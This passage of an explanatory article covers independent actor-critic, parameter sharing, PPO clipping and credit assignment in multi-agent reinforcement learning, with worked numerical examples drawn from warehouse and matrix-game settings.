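# Independent actor-critic and parameter sharing in multi-agent reinforcement learning

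## Background: several agents learning in one environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, act and learn at the same time in one environment. When the agents are neural networks, each can have its own network that learns only from that agent's experience, or all of them can use copies of a single network that learns from everyone's experience. Using a single network is called parameter sharing. It often speeds up learning, but it can also keep agents from taking up different roles. Independent actor-critic is a simple and widely used algorithm for training separate networks, though researchers also often run it with one shared network.

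*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated warehouse, laid out as a grid, where robots must find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and then put them back. A robot can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf. It observes only the 3×3 block of squares around it. Robots receive a reward only when a delivery is completed, so a robot that starts out moving at random may wander for a very long time before it learns anything.

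### States, observations and rewards

The *state* of the warehouse is a complete description of it at one moment: the position of every robot and shelf, and which shelves are on request. No robot sees all of this. Each one receives an *observation*, here its 3×3 block, and chooses an *action*. Since one block leaves out nearly everything, it helps a robot to remember its *history*, which is what it has observed and done so far. A *policy* turns a history into probabilities over actions. Many papers write the policy as a function of the latest observation alone. Sometimes this is only shorthand, because a recurrent network carries the history in its internal state. In other cases the policy does use only the latest observation, and Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with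 a memory.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. The designer chooses whose rewards go into the sum. When a robot delivers a shelf, either that robot alone receives a reward or the whole team does. A robot can learn much more about its own actions from individual rewards, but they give it no reason to make way for another robot with a more urgent load. A team reward does give it a reason, but a robot that did nothing useful all episode receives the same return as the one that did the work. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Papoudakis and colleagues give all robots in the warehouse identical rewards, whereas Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each robot its own, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

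The formal model behind all this is the partially observable Markov game. In the notation of Christianos and colleagues it is a tuple

$$(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{O^i\}, \{A^i\}, \Omega, \mathcal{P}, \{R^i\})$$

where

- $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, N\}$ is the set of agents and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states;
- $O^i$ and $A^i$ are the observations and actions open to agent $i$;
- $\Omega$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, and $\mathcal{P}$ the probability of each next state, once all agents have acted;
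- $R^i$ is the reward function of agent $i$, which depends on the state, on the actions of all agents and on the state that follows.

Agent $i$'s return is $G^i = \sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t$, where $r^i_t$ is its reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The goal is to learn a set of policies in which each $\pi_i$ maximises the expected $G^i$ when the other policies are held fixed.

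Agents can meet that condition and still miss the highest payoff, even when they all share the same reward. In one of the small matrix games that Papoudakis and colleagues use, one pair of actions gives both players a payoff of 7. If either player switches alone, the payoff drops to 6, 0 or −30, so neither gains by switching alone. A different pair of actions gives both players 11, but they can reach it only by switching together.

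When all agents have the same reward function, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of cooperative problems. The number of possible joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the episode, which makes exact solutions infeasible for all but very small problems. Researchers therefore use approximate methods that improve a policy step by step.

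### Policy gradients and the critic

Let $\theta_i$ stand for the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of the network that represents agent $i$'s policy. A policy gradient method estimates which small change to $\theta_i$ would raise the expected return $J$, and makes it:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G^i_t \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta_i)\right]$$

Here $h^i_t$ is the agent's history at step $t$, $a^i_t$ is the action it took, and $G^i_t$ is the return, the discounted reward it collected from that step onwards. The term with the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the return sets how far to go in that direction. (Strictly, each term also carries a factor $\gamma^t$, which common implementations drop.) The expectation is over episodes that all agents generate together, so the other agents enter the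 formula only through the rewards and observations they help to cause.

Applying this directly to returns from complete episodes gives the REINFORCE algorithm, whose gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose a robot has two equally likely actions, one leading to a return of 11 and the other to a return of 9, and its policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first action. The log-probability term is then +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, so each sample of the gradient is either +5.5 or −4.5. The average, +0.5, is correct, but each sample is roughly ten times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign. Subtracting 10 from both returns removes the noise in this example, because both samples become +0.5.

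Subtracting such a baseline is legitimate because it leaves the average gradient alone. For any number $b(h)$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, b(h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) = b(h)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = 0,$$

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The best-known choice of baseline is the return that the agent can expect from its present situation, and a second function, the *critic*, learns to predict it. The critic is usually a neural network too, written $V(h; \phi_i)$ with parameters $\phi_i$. The policy then goes by the name of *actor*, and the pair makes an actor-critic method.

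What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the *advantage*, $A(h, a) = Q(h, a) - V(h)$, where $Q(h, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in history $h$. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. Most actor-critic methods do not learn $Q$ and $V$ separately. They use the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

$$\delta^i_t = r^i_t + \gamma V(h^i_{t+1}; \phi_i) - V(h^i_t; \phi_i)$$

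Suppose a robot is carrying a requested shelf and the critic predicts a return of 0.6. The robot turns away from the workstation, receives no reward, and the critic's prediction falls to 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is $0 + 0.396 - 0.6 = -0.204$, and the update makes that turn less likely. The robot learns this without waiting for the end of the episode, which matters a good deal when rewards are as rare as in the warehouse. The TD error would equal the advantage on average if the critic were exact, but a critic in training makes errors that pass into the actor's updates. The method therefore reduces noise but introduces some bias.

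### Centralised training, decentralised execution

An operator could run the whole warehouse with one controller that reads every robot's observation and picks every robot's action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. With four actions per robot, four robots have 256 joint actions and sixteen have more than four billion. Such a controller also needs constant, reliable communication. At the other extreme, each robot could learn on the job from only its own observations and rewards.

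Most research takes a middle course, centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE). Training takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' observations and parameters. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Actor-critic methods suit this division well because only the actor has to run after training, so the critic can use information that the agents will not have during execution. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) presents COMA, a method built on such a *centralised critic*, which takes in the global state and the actions of all agents. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and applies the term to any use of centralised information or coordination that is available in training but not in execution.

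### Separate networks, full sharing, and full sharing with an ID

Three arrangements of the actor's parameters are common in the literature. The table uses the abbreviations from *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) and *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

| Arrangement | Policy of agent $i$ | Abbreviation | Two agents with identical histories |
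|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | $\pi(a^i \mid h^i; \theta_i)$ | NoPS | can have different action probabilities |
| Full sharing | $\pi(a^i \mid h^i; \theta)$ | FuPS | always have the same action probabilities |
| Full sharing with agent ID | $\pi(a^i \mid h^i, \mathrm{id}^i; \theta)$ | FuPS+ID | can have different action probabilities |

The only difference between the first two formulas is the missing subscript on $\theta$. Under full sharing, all agents use one set of parameters, which every agent's experience updates. Two robots in different aisles can still act differently, because they observe different things and one function can give different outputs for different inputs. But the network cannot tell robots apart when their histories match, unless each robot adds an agent ID to its input. The ID is normally a one-hot vector, which has a one in the agent's own place and zeros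 elsewhere, so the second of four robots adds (0, 1, 0, 0). Critics come in the same three arrangements, and most implementations use the same arrangement for actor and critic. Partial sharing lies between the extremes, with some parameters common to all agents and others belonging to one agent or one group.

None of this settles whether the learning is independent. "Independent" describes what information each learner uses: an independent learner's actor and critic work from that agent's own observations and actions, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. "Shared" describes where the parameters live. A method can be both. Foerster and colleagues trained one actor and one critic for all agents and still called the method independent, on the ground that each agent's critic estimates a purely local value. All four combinations exist:

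- separate networks with local critics, which is what Christianos and colleagues mean by independent actor-critic in their 2020 experiments;
- one shared network with a local critic, which the same authors list as a different baseline, "shared network actor-critic", and which is close to what Foerster and colleagues had called independent actor-critic;
- shared actors with a centralised critic, as in COMA;
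- separate actors, each with a centralised critic of its own, as in the algorithm MADDPG.

Researchers disagree on whether agents that share parameters count as independent learners. Papoudakis and colleagues class independent actor-critic methods as having no centralised training, and then run them both with and without shared parameters. Amato would count the shared runs as CTDE, because robots that learn entirely on their own could not pool their updates in one network. Amato also points out that the impressive results for IPPO, an independent version of PPO, come from implementations that share parameters. A reader who takes "independent" to mean "separate networks" will wrongly credit those results to separate networks.

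### How the two ideas grew up together

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared simulated hunters that learned alone with hunters that cooperated to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. Two hunters that used and updated one common policy learned much faster than two independent ones, though both pairs ended up equally good. Tan left open whether homogeneous agents (agents that are interchangeable for the task) could learn to divide the labour and specialise. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied sharing to deep networks. They compared a centralised controller, separate policies trained side by side, and a single policy trained on all agents' experience with the agent's index among its inputs, and found the single policy the most scalable. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep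 Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Chu and Ye with the same step in the same year. Also in 2017, Foerster and colleagues named independent actor-critic, describing it as the simplest way to apply policy gradients to several agents, each with its own actor and critic. They used it only as a baseline, and their implementation shared one actor and one critic among all agents to speed up learning, so the name has since referred both to agents with separate networks and to agents that share them.

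### The test environments

Much of the evidence on separate and shared networks comes from seven environments. They differ mainly in whether they reward *specialisation*. An environment rewards specialisation if its best joint policy contains at least two distinct policies that the agents could not simply swap.

- In StarCraft battles, a team of units, each under the control of its own agent, fights an enemy team with fixed policies, and each agent observes only what lies within a certain radius.
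- The multi-robot warehouse is the one described above; in a coloured variant, which Christianos and colleagues introduced in 2021, each robot earns reward only for shelves of one colour.
- In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and a group can pick up an item only if the agents' levels add up to at least the level of the item.
- In blind-particle spread, every agent has a colour that it cannot observe and must find its way to the landmark of that colour.
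- In dispersion, as *Beyond Local Views* (2024) describes it, agents set out from a common starting position and must each go to a different particle of food.
- In navigation, which like dispersion runs on the two-dimensional robot simulator *VMAS* (2022), agents steer towards goals that may be the same for all of them, different for each, or a mixture.
- In multi-agent MuJoCo, several agents jointly move one simulated robot body, each of them controlling some of its joints.

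## How one independent actor-critic update works

In independent actor-critic (IAC) with separate networks, each agent $i$ has its own actor parameters $\theta_i$ and critic parameters $\phi_i$, which no other agent reads or changes. In each training cycle, every agent receives an observation and samples an action from its own policy. The environment carries out all the actions at once, and each agent receives a reward and a new observation. Each agent then computes a TD error from its own critic's predictions and uses it to update both its critic and its actor.

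### The two losses

Programmers usually write an update as a loss, a quantity that the optimiser tries to make smaller. Christianos and colleagues give one loss for each agent's actor and one for its critic. With histories in place of single observations, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}(\theta_i) = -\,\delta^i_t \,\log \pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta_i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}(\phi_i) = \left(y^i_t - V(h^i_t; \phi_i)\right)^2, \qquad y^i_t = r^i_t + \gamma V(h^i_{t+1}; \phi_i)$$

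The target $y^i_t$ is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next situation, so the critic's loss is simply the square of the TD error $\delta^i_t$. Some texts, among them *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), put a factor of ½ in front of the critic's loss to cancel the 2 that appears on differentiating. Leaving it out has the same effect as doubling the critic's learning rate. With the ½, one step of gradient descent on each loss gives

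$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \beta\, \delta^i_t\, \nabla V(h^i_t; \phi_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, \delta^i_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta_i)$$

where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the learning rates of critic and actor.

These steps follow from the losses only if the program treats $y^i_t$ and $\delta^i_t$ as constants when it differentiates. Otherwise the critic's update would also change the later prediction to match the earlier one, even though the later one is based on more information. In the actor's loss, $\delta^i_t$ only weights the log-probability.

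The pseudocode below adapts a version by Amato, which updates after every step.

```
give each agent i an actor θ_i and a critic φ_i
for each episode:
    each agent i starts a new history h_i
    until the episode ends:
        each agent i samples a_i from π(· | h_i ; θ_i)
        the environment carries out all actions together
        for each agent i:
            receive reward r_i and observation o_i
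            h_next = h_i with a_i and o_i appended
            v_next = 0 if the episode has ended, else V(h_next ; φ_i)
            δ_i    = r_i + γ · v_next − V(h_i ; φ_i)
            φ_i    = φ_i + β · δ_i · ∇V(h_i ; φ_i)
            θ_i    = θ_i + α · δ_i · ∇log π(a_i | h_i ; θ_i)
            h_i    = h_next
```

Every quantity inside the inner loop carries the index $i$. The agents meet only in the line where the environment carries out their actions.

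### A worked example with two agents

Suppose that two agents work for a team reward. Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022), in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the update for this case with a single reward $r$ for everyone but separate value parameters for each agent. Let the reward at this step be 1 and the discount factor 0.9. Agent 1's critic values the present situation at 2 and the next one at 3. Agent 2's critic values them at 4 and 3. The TD errors are

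$$\delta^1 = 1 + 0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 1.7, \qquad \delta^2 = 1 + 0.9 \times 3 - 4 = -0.3$$

The same reward therefore makes agent 1's action more likely and agent 2's action less likely.

Suppose agent 1 has two actions and chooses between them with equal probability. As in the earlier REINFORCE example, its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the action it took, which starts at 0. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is one minus the probability, here 0.5. With an actor learning rate of 0.1 and a TD error of 1.7, the log-odds rise by $0.1 \times 1.7 \times 0.5 = 0.085$, and the probability of the action rises from 0.5 to about 0.521. If the probability had started at 0.9, the derivative would have been only 0.1, and the same TD error would have raised the probability to only about 0.9015.

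The simplest critic is a table with one entry per history, where $\nabla V$ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's value for the present situation rises from 2 to $2 + 0.1 \times 1.7 = 2.17$, a tenth of the way to the target of 3.7. Under the same settings, the probability of agent 2's action falls from 0.5 to about 0.496, and agent 2's value falls from 4 to 3.97. In a neural network, these updates would also change the predictions for other histories, because all the predictions depend on the same weights.

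Both critics estimate the team's future return, but they start far apart partly because neither has finished learning. Their estimates would still differ after learning because the agents observe different things. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that, assuming agents remember a fixed number of past steps, a local critic converges to an average of the true value over everything the other agents may have observed and may be doing. In the warehouse, agent 2 might see a teammate with a requested shelf, which makes a high prediction reasonable, while agent 1 sees only empty floor.

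The update does not address the credit assignment problem. If agent 1 was turning on the spot while agent 2 made the delivery, the update makes agent 1 more likely to turn on the spot. These errors would average out over many samples if agent 2's policy stayed fixed, but it changes during training.

### Critics that estimate V and critics that estimate Q

When Foerster and colleagues named IAC, they tested it with two kinds of critic. The first estimates $V(h^i)$, a single number for each history, and uses the TD error as the advantage, as above. The second estimates $Q(h^i, a^i)$, so its network has one output per action. Averaging these outputs over the agent's own policy gives the value of the situation, and the advantage follows by subtraction:

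$$A(h^i, a^i) = Q(h^i, a^i) - \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h^i)\, Q(h^i, a)$$

Suppose a Q-critic estimates a value of 3.7 for agent 1's chosen action and 0.3 for the other. With equal probabilities, the average is 2 and the advantage is again 1.7. With a V-critic, the reward of 1 is part of the TD error, so it affects the actor immediately. With a Q-critic, the reward appears only in the critic's target, $r + \gamma Q(h', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent samples next. A lucky reward therefore affects the actor only to the extent that it has changed the critic's estimates. This makes the actor's updates less noisy, but they depend more on the critic's estimate for every action being accurate.

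Amato also gives a simpler version that uses $Q$ instead of the advantage, so it lacks the noise reduction of a baseline.

Amato describes the V-critic as the common choice, since a critic that only evaluates the policy doesn't need to rank actions. It also has less to learn. The evidence on performance is mixed. In StarCraft experiments by Foerster and colleagues, where agents shared one network, teams of five wraiths (flying units) won 57% of battles with the Q-critic and 18% with the V-critic, while teams of five marines won 58% with the Q-critic and 63% with the V-critic.

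### What implementations add

Few implementations use this cycle without additions. Most of the usual additions come from single-agent learning, particularly from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016).

One weakness of the bare update is that news of a reward travels slowly. Imagine a warehouse robot whose critic still predicts 0 everywhere, and which now makes its first delivery. Only the last action has a TD error other than zero. The action before it will benefit only when the robot comes through the same situation again and finds that its critic now predicts something. An *n-step return* waits for $n$ rewards before it falls back on the critic:

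$$A^i_t = r^i_t + \gamma r^i_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r^i_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(h^i_{t+n}; \phi_i) - V(h^i_t; \phi_i)$$

With $n = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last five actions before the delivery have advantages between 0.96 and 1. The estimates are also noisier, because each sum now includes chance events and other agents' choices from five steps. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) removes the need to pick a single $n$. It adds up the TD errors from step $t$ onwards, multiplying the error $l$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the single TD error, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the longest return available. With the common values $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error twenty steps later still has a weight of 0.29.

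A second weakness is that consecutive steps of one episode are very similar, so an agent that learns from them in order keeps making nearly the same correction. Some algorithms avoid this by storing old experience and sampling from it at random, but the plain policy gradient needs data from the current policy. Mnih and colleagues instead ran many copies of the environment in parallel, reasoning that the copies would be in different situations at any moment. Their version updates the network whenever any copy has a batch ready, while the synchronous version, A2C, waits for all copies and makes one update. Christianos and colleagues used four copies and 5-step returns, so each agent learned from 20 transitions per update. With four robots, there are sixteen simulated robots but only four actors, because each robot uses its own network in all four copies.

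An *entropy bonus* keeps the policy from settling too early by rewarding the actor for high entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. For two actions, entropy is 0.69 at equal probabilities and 0.06 at 99 to 1. With the usual coefficient of 0.01, the even policy's bonus is only about 0.006 larger. This difference matters when advantages are close to zero, but hardly at all when one action is clearly better. The bonus therefore suits a warehouse where a robot may go a long time without any reward. In IAC, each agent's bonus depends only on its own policy, so it doesn't encourage the agents to explore differently from one another.

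*Recurrent memory* stands in for the full history, which soon becomes too long to feed into a network. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size vector and updates it with each new observation. Foerster and colleagues used a layer of 128 gated recurrent units. Training has to process each stretch of experience in order, because the vector at each step depends on the steps before. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) instead gave the network the last few observations side by side, which takes less computation.

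Many implementations combine everything into a single loss per agent,

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} + c_v\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} - c_e\, H(\pi_i)$$

where $H(\pi_i)$ is the entropy of the agent's policy. This is necessary when one agent's actor and critic have their first layers in common, as in the experiments of Mnih and colleagues and of Foerster and colleagues. (Those layers belong to one agent's two functions, which is a separate matter from sharing parameters between agents.) The coefficients have barely changed over the years. Christianos and colleagues used $c_v = 0.5$ and $c_e = 0.01$ and capped the length of the gradient at 0.5. The same three numbers appear in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), where each agent defending a computer network has its own actor-critic network and optimiser.

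### The clipped update and independent PPO

A2C uses each batch of experience for one update and then throws it away. This is wasteful when simulation is slow, but simply repeating the update on the same batch is risky. After the first step, the data no longer come from the current policy, and further steps can push the policy a long way on the strength of a few samples. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for single agents, changes the actor's objective so that a batch can serve several times. For agent $i$ it uses the ratio between the new and the old probability of the action taken,

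$$\rho^i_t = \frac{\pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta_i)}{\pi(a^i_t \mid h^i_t; \theta_i^{\text{old}})}$$

and maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\left(\rho^i_t A^i_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho^i_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A^i_t\right)$$

where $\text{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

In *independent PPO* (IPPO), each agent's actor maximises this objective, with advantages from a critic that uses only that agent's observations. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes it with a separate policy and value function for every agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who introduced the name, shared one actor and one critic among all agents and summed their losses. They also clipped changes to the critic's value estimates.

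Agent 1 from the worked example shows how clipping works. The old probability of its action was 0.5 and the advantage is 1.7. The ratio starts at 1, where the gradient is the same as in IAC, so the first step again raises the probability to 0.521. If the batch holds only this transition and the learning rate stays at 0.1, four more steps raise it to 0.604. The ratio is now 1.21, above the limit of 1.2, so the objective is fixed at $1.2 \times 1.7 = 2.04$ and its gradient is zero. Without clipping, a sixth step would raise the probability further. The fifth step still took the probability slightly past 0.6, where the ratio equals 1.2. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* points out that clipping limits the incentive to move the policy but does not bound the ratio itself. In a large network, updates for other situations can move the ratio much further past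 the limit.

The minimum in the formula matters when earlier updates have moved an action's probability in the wrong direction. Agent 2's action has an advantage of −0.3, so its probability should fall. Suppose updates for other situations have raised it instead, giving a ratio of 1.5. The clipped term is $1.2 \times (-0.3) = -0.36$ and the unclipped term is $1.5 \times (-0.3) = -0.45$. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the next step can lower the probability, whereas the clipped term alone would give no gradient to correct the error.

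Because the limits apply to a ratio, they allow only small absolute increases in the probability of rare actions. An action with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, however good it turned out to be.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with one agent each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without any clipping or penalty it was −0.39, mainly because the score collapsed on one task. Clipping may have a further benefit with several agents, because each agent's policy is part of the others' environment. Limiting how fast one policy changes should therefore make the environment steadier for the rest. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for IPPO's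 results, and found that a lower learning rate could not replace clipping.

### What each agent stores, sends and needs

| | During training | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | actor, critic, optimiser data, recent experience | actor, memory of the current episode |
| Receives | own observations and rewards | own observations |
| Sends to other agents | nothing | nothing |

A team reward is the only information in the table that an agent cannot always produce itself. Some part of the system has to add up the team's deliveries and send the result to every robot.

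It may be surprising that agents working for a common return can leave out each other's parameters altogether. The reason is that they choose their actions separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \prod_j \pi(a^j \mid h^j; \theta_j) = \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi(a^i \mid h^i; \theta_i)$$

All the other terms vanish because they do not contain $\theta_i$. Amato credits Peshkin and colleagues with showing in 2000 that separate gradient steps on the team return therefore add up to one gradient step on the joint policy. For REINFORCE, this guarantees convergence to a local optimum even though the agents exchange no data, provided that they all run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes. With learned critics, the equivalence holds only as far as the critics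 are accurate.

Memory grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (2026) calculates the memory needed by satellites that each train their own PPO networks, with an actor and a critic for each of two decision stages. Each satellite has about 95,100 parameters, which take up 372 kilobytes. Training requires about 2.2 megabytes per satellite, mostly for recent experience and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for every parameter. At run time, each satellite needs 374 kilobytes, including the critics, which it could delete once in service. A hundred such satellites would need about 220 megabytes for training, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

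Computation also grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, because each one adds an actor and a critic to run and update. On one processor, Christianos and colleagues measured 1 minute 41 seconds per 100,000 steps of IAC with two robots in their smallest warehouse, and 2 minutes 49 seconds, about 1.7 times as long, with four. These times include the simulator. If each agent has its own computer, the load on each computer need not grow unless observations get longer as the team grows. A robot that sees a 3×3 block has the same size of input in a team of two or twenty, but if every agent's input has a slot for every other agent, the total size of all the networks' input layers grows with the square of the team's size.

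The amount of experience each agent collects does not depend on the size of the team. *Graph-SND* (2026) uses the same IPPO settings for teams of 4, 8, 16 and 100. It runs 32 parallel environments for 128 steps, which gives each agent 4,096 transitions per round of training, and the learner goes through them four times. A team of 100 collects 409,600 transitions per round, but with separate networks each agent learns only from its own 4,096.

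## Where independent learners go wrong, and how well they do

Single-agent methods assume that the environment follows fixed rules, but an independent learner's environment includes other agents, whose behavior changes as they learn. These agents also influence the reward, so a learner can receive credit for something a teammate did. And because all agents update at once, each one calculates its update from teammate behavior that is about to change.

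### A moving target for the critic

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the critic's problem with a one-move game in which two agents make breakfast together and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses milk | Agent 2 chooses vodka |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses cereal | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses pickles | 0 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that agent 2 chooses milk. Agent 1's expected reward is then $3p$ for cereal and $1-p$ for pickles. At $p = 0.5$, cereal is worth 1.5 and pickles 0.5. If agent 2 moves to $p = 0.1$, cereal is worth 0.3 and pickles 0.9, so agent 1's better choice switches from cereal to pickles even though the rules of the game are the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

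Agent 1's critic does not observe agent 2's choice, so it can learn about the change only from payoffs. A table-based critic with a learning rate of 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, closes a tenth of the gap at each visit, so about 35% of the error remains ten visits after the change. A higher learning rate would shorten the lag but make the critic more sensitive to chance. Even with $p$ fixed at 0.5, the payoff for cereal is 3 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that independent learners cannot always distinguish randomness in the environment from a teammate's exploration.

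In longer tasks the error spreads because the critic's target includes its own prediction for the next situation, so an outdated prediction distorts the targets for all the situations that lead to it. With separate networks, some agents may also improve faster than others, which makes the changes harder to follow.

In the breakfast game, a critic that sees both choices has an easier task because each of the four combinations has a fixed payoff, so one sample of each is enough. In longer tasks, a centralised critic has a moving target too, because the value of a situation depends on what all the agents will do next. Lyu and colleagues still expect it to learn more stably when the team is not too large, since its targets do not vary with actions it cannot see.

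### Credit for a team reward

Credit assignment gets harder as the team grows. If $n$ robots contribute independently and equally to the variation in the team's return, each robot's behaviour accounts for only $1/n$ of it, which is half in a team of two and 1% in a team of a hundred.

One remedy is the *difference reward*: the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if this agent had taken some default action instead. It normally requires an extra simulation for each agent, and a designer has to choose the default action. COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced alongside independent actor-critic, avoids both by using a centralised critic. For agent $i$ it calculates

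$$A^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid h^i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, b)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ is the part of it that the other agents chose, and $b$ runs over the actions open to agent $i$. The second term is a *counterfactual baseline*, the return to expect if the others had acted as they did and agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh from its policy.

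Suppose robot 2 stands at the workstation with a requested shelf and delivers it with probability 0.5, while robot 1 is turning somewhere else. We count only the immediate reward, so $Q$ is 1 if robot 2 delivers and 0 otherwise, whatever robot 1 does. When robot 2 delivers, robot 1's baseline is 1 and its advantage is 0, so its policy does not change. Robot 2's baseline is 0.5 and its advantage is 0.5. With the ordinary baseline $V(s) = 0.5$, both robots would have an advantage of 0.5, and robot 1 would learn to turn.

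Calculating the baseline takes little compute. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action of agent $i$, so with five agents and ten actions each it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. Its estimates still have to be accurate for joint actions the team has rarely or never tried.

### Updates that help alone and hurt together

Simultaneous updates can interfere with each other even when the critics and credit assignment are perfect. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a number and both receive the product, $r = a^1 a^2$, as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and learns only the mean. The means start at $\mu^1 = -0.25$ and $\mu^2 = 0.25$. Since the agents draw independently,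 the initial expected reward is $\mu^1 \mu^2 = -0.0625$.

The gradient for agent 1 is $\mu^2$, which is positive, so agent 1 should raise its mean. The gradient for agent 2 is $\mu^1$, which is negative, so agent 2 should lower its mean. The size of each step depends on the algorithm. *Trust region* methods limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For normal distributions with variance 1, this is half the squared distance between the means, so the limit of 0.5 that Kuba and colleagues use lets each mean move by up to 1.

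| Who moves | $\mu^1$ | $\mu^2$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

Each agent's change would improve the result if the other agent did not change. But both change at once, agent 1 to positive and agent 2 to negative, which makes the result much worse than at the start.

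This is consistent with the earlier result that separate gradient steps on the team return add up to one gradient step on the joint policy, because that result concerns only the direction of the step, and a gradient predicts improvement only for small steps. If both agents move by $h$, the expected reward is $-(h - 0.25)^2$. It rises until $h = 0.25$, returns to its starting value at $h = 0.5$, and then keeps falling. Smaller steps would prevent the loss, but they would lead both means to zero, where both gradients vanish. The reward there is 0, although it could grow without limit if the two means had the same sign. Only sampling noise would push the agents away from that point.

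### Updating one agent at a time

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Kuba and colleagues propose. Agent 1 updates first, so $\mu^1$ is already 0.75 when agent 2 calculates its gradient, and agent 2 raises its mean instead of lowering it. Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) and HAPPO, its counterpart with PPO's clipping.

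The method works for any cooperative game because a joint advantage splits into a sum of individual ones. For two agents,

$$A(s, a^1, a^2) = A^1(s, a^1) + A^2(s, a^1, a^2)$$

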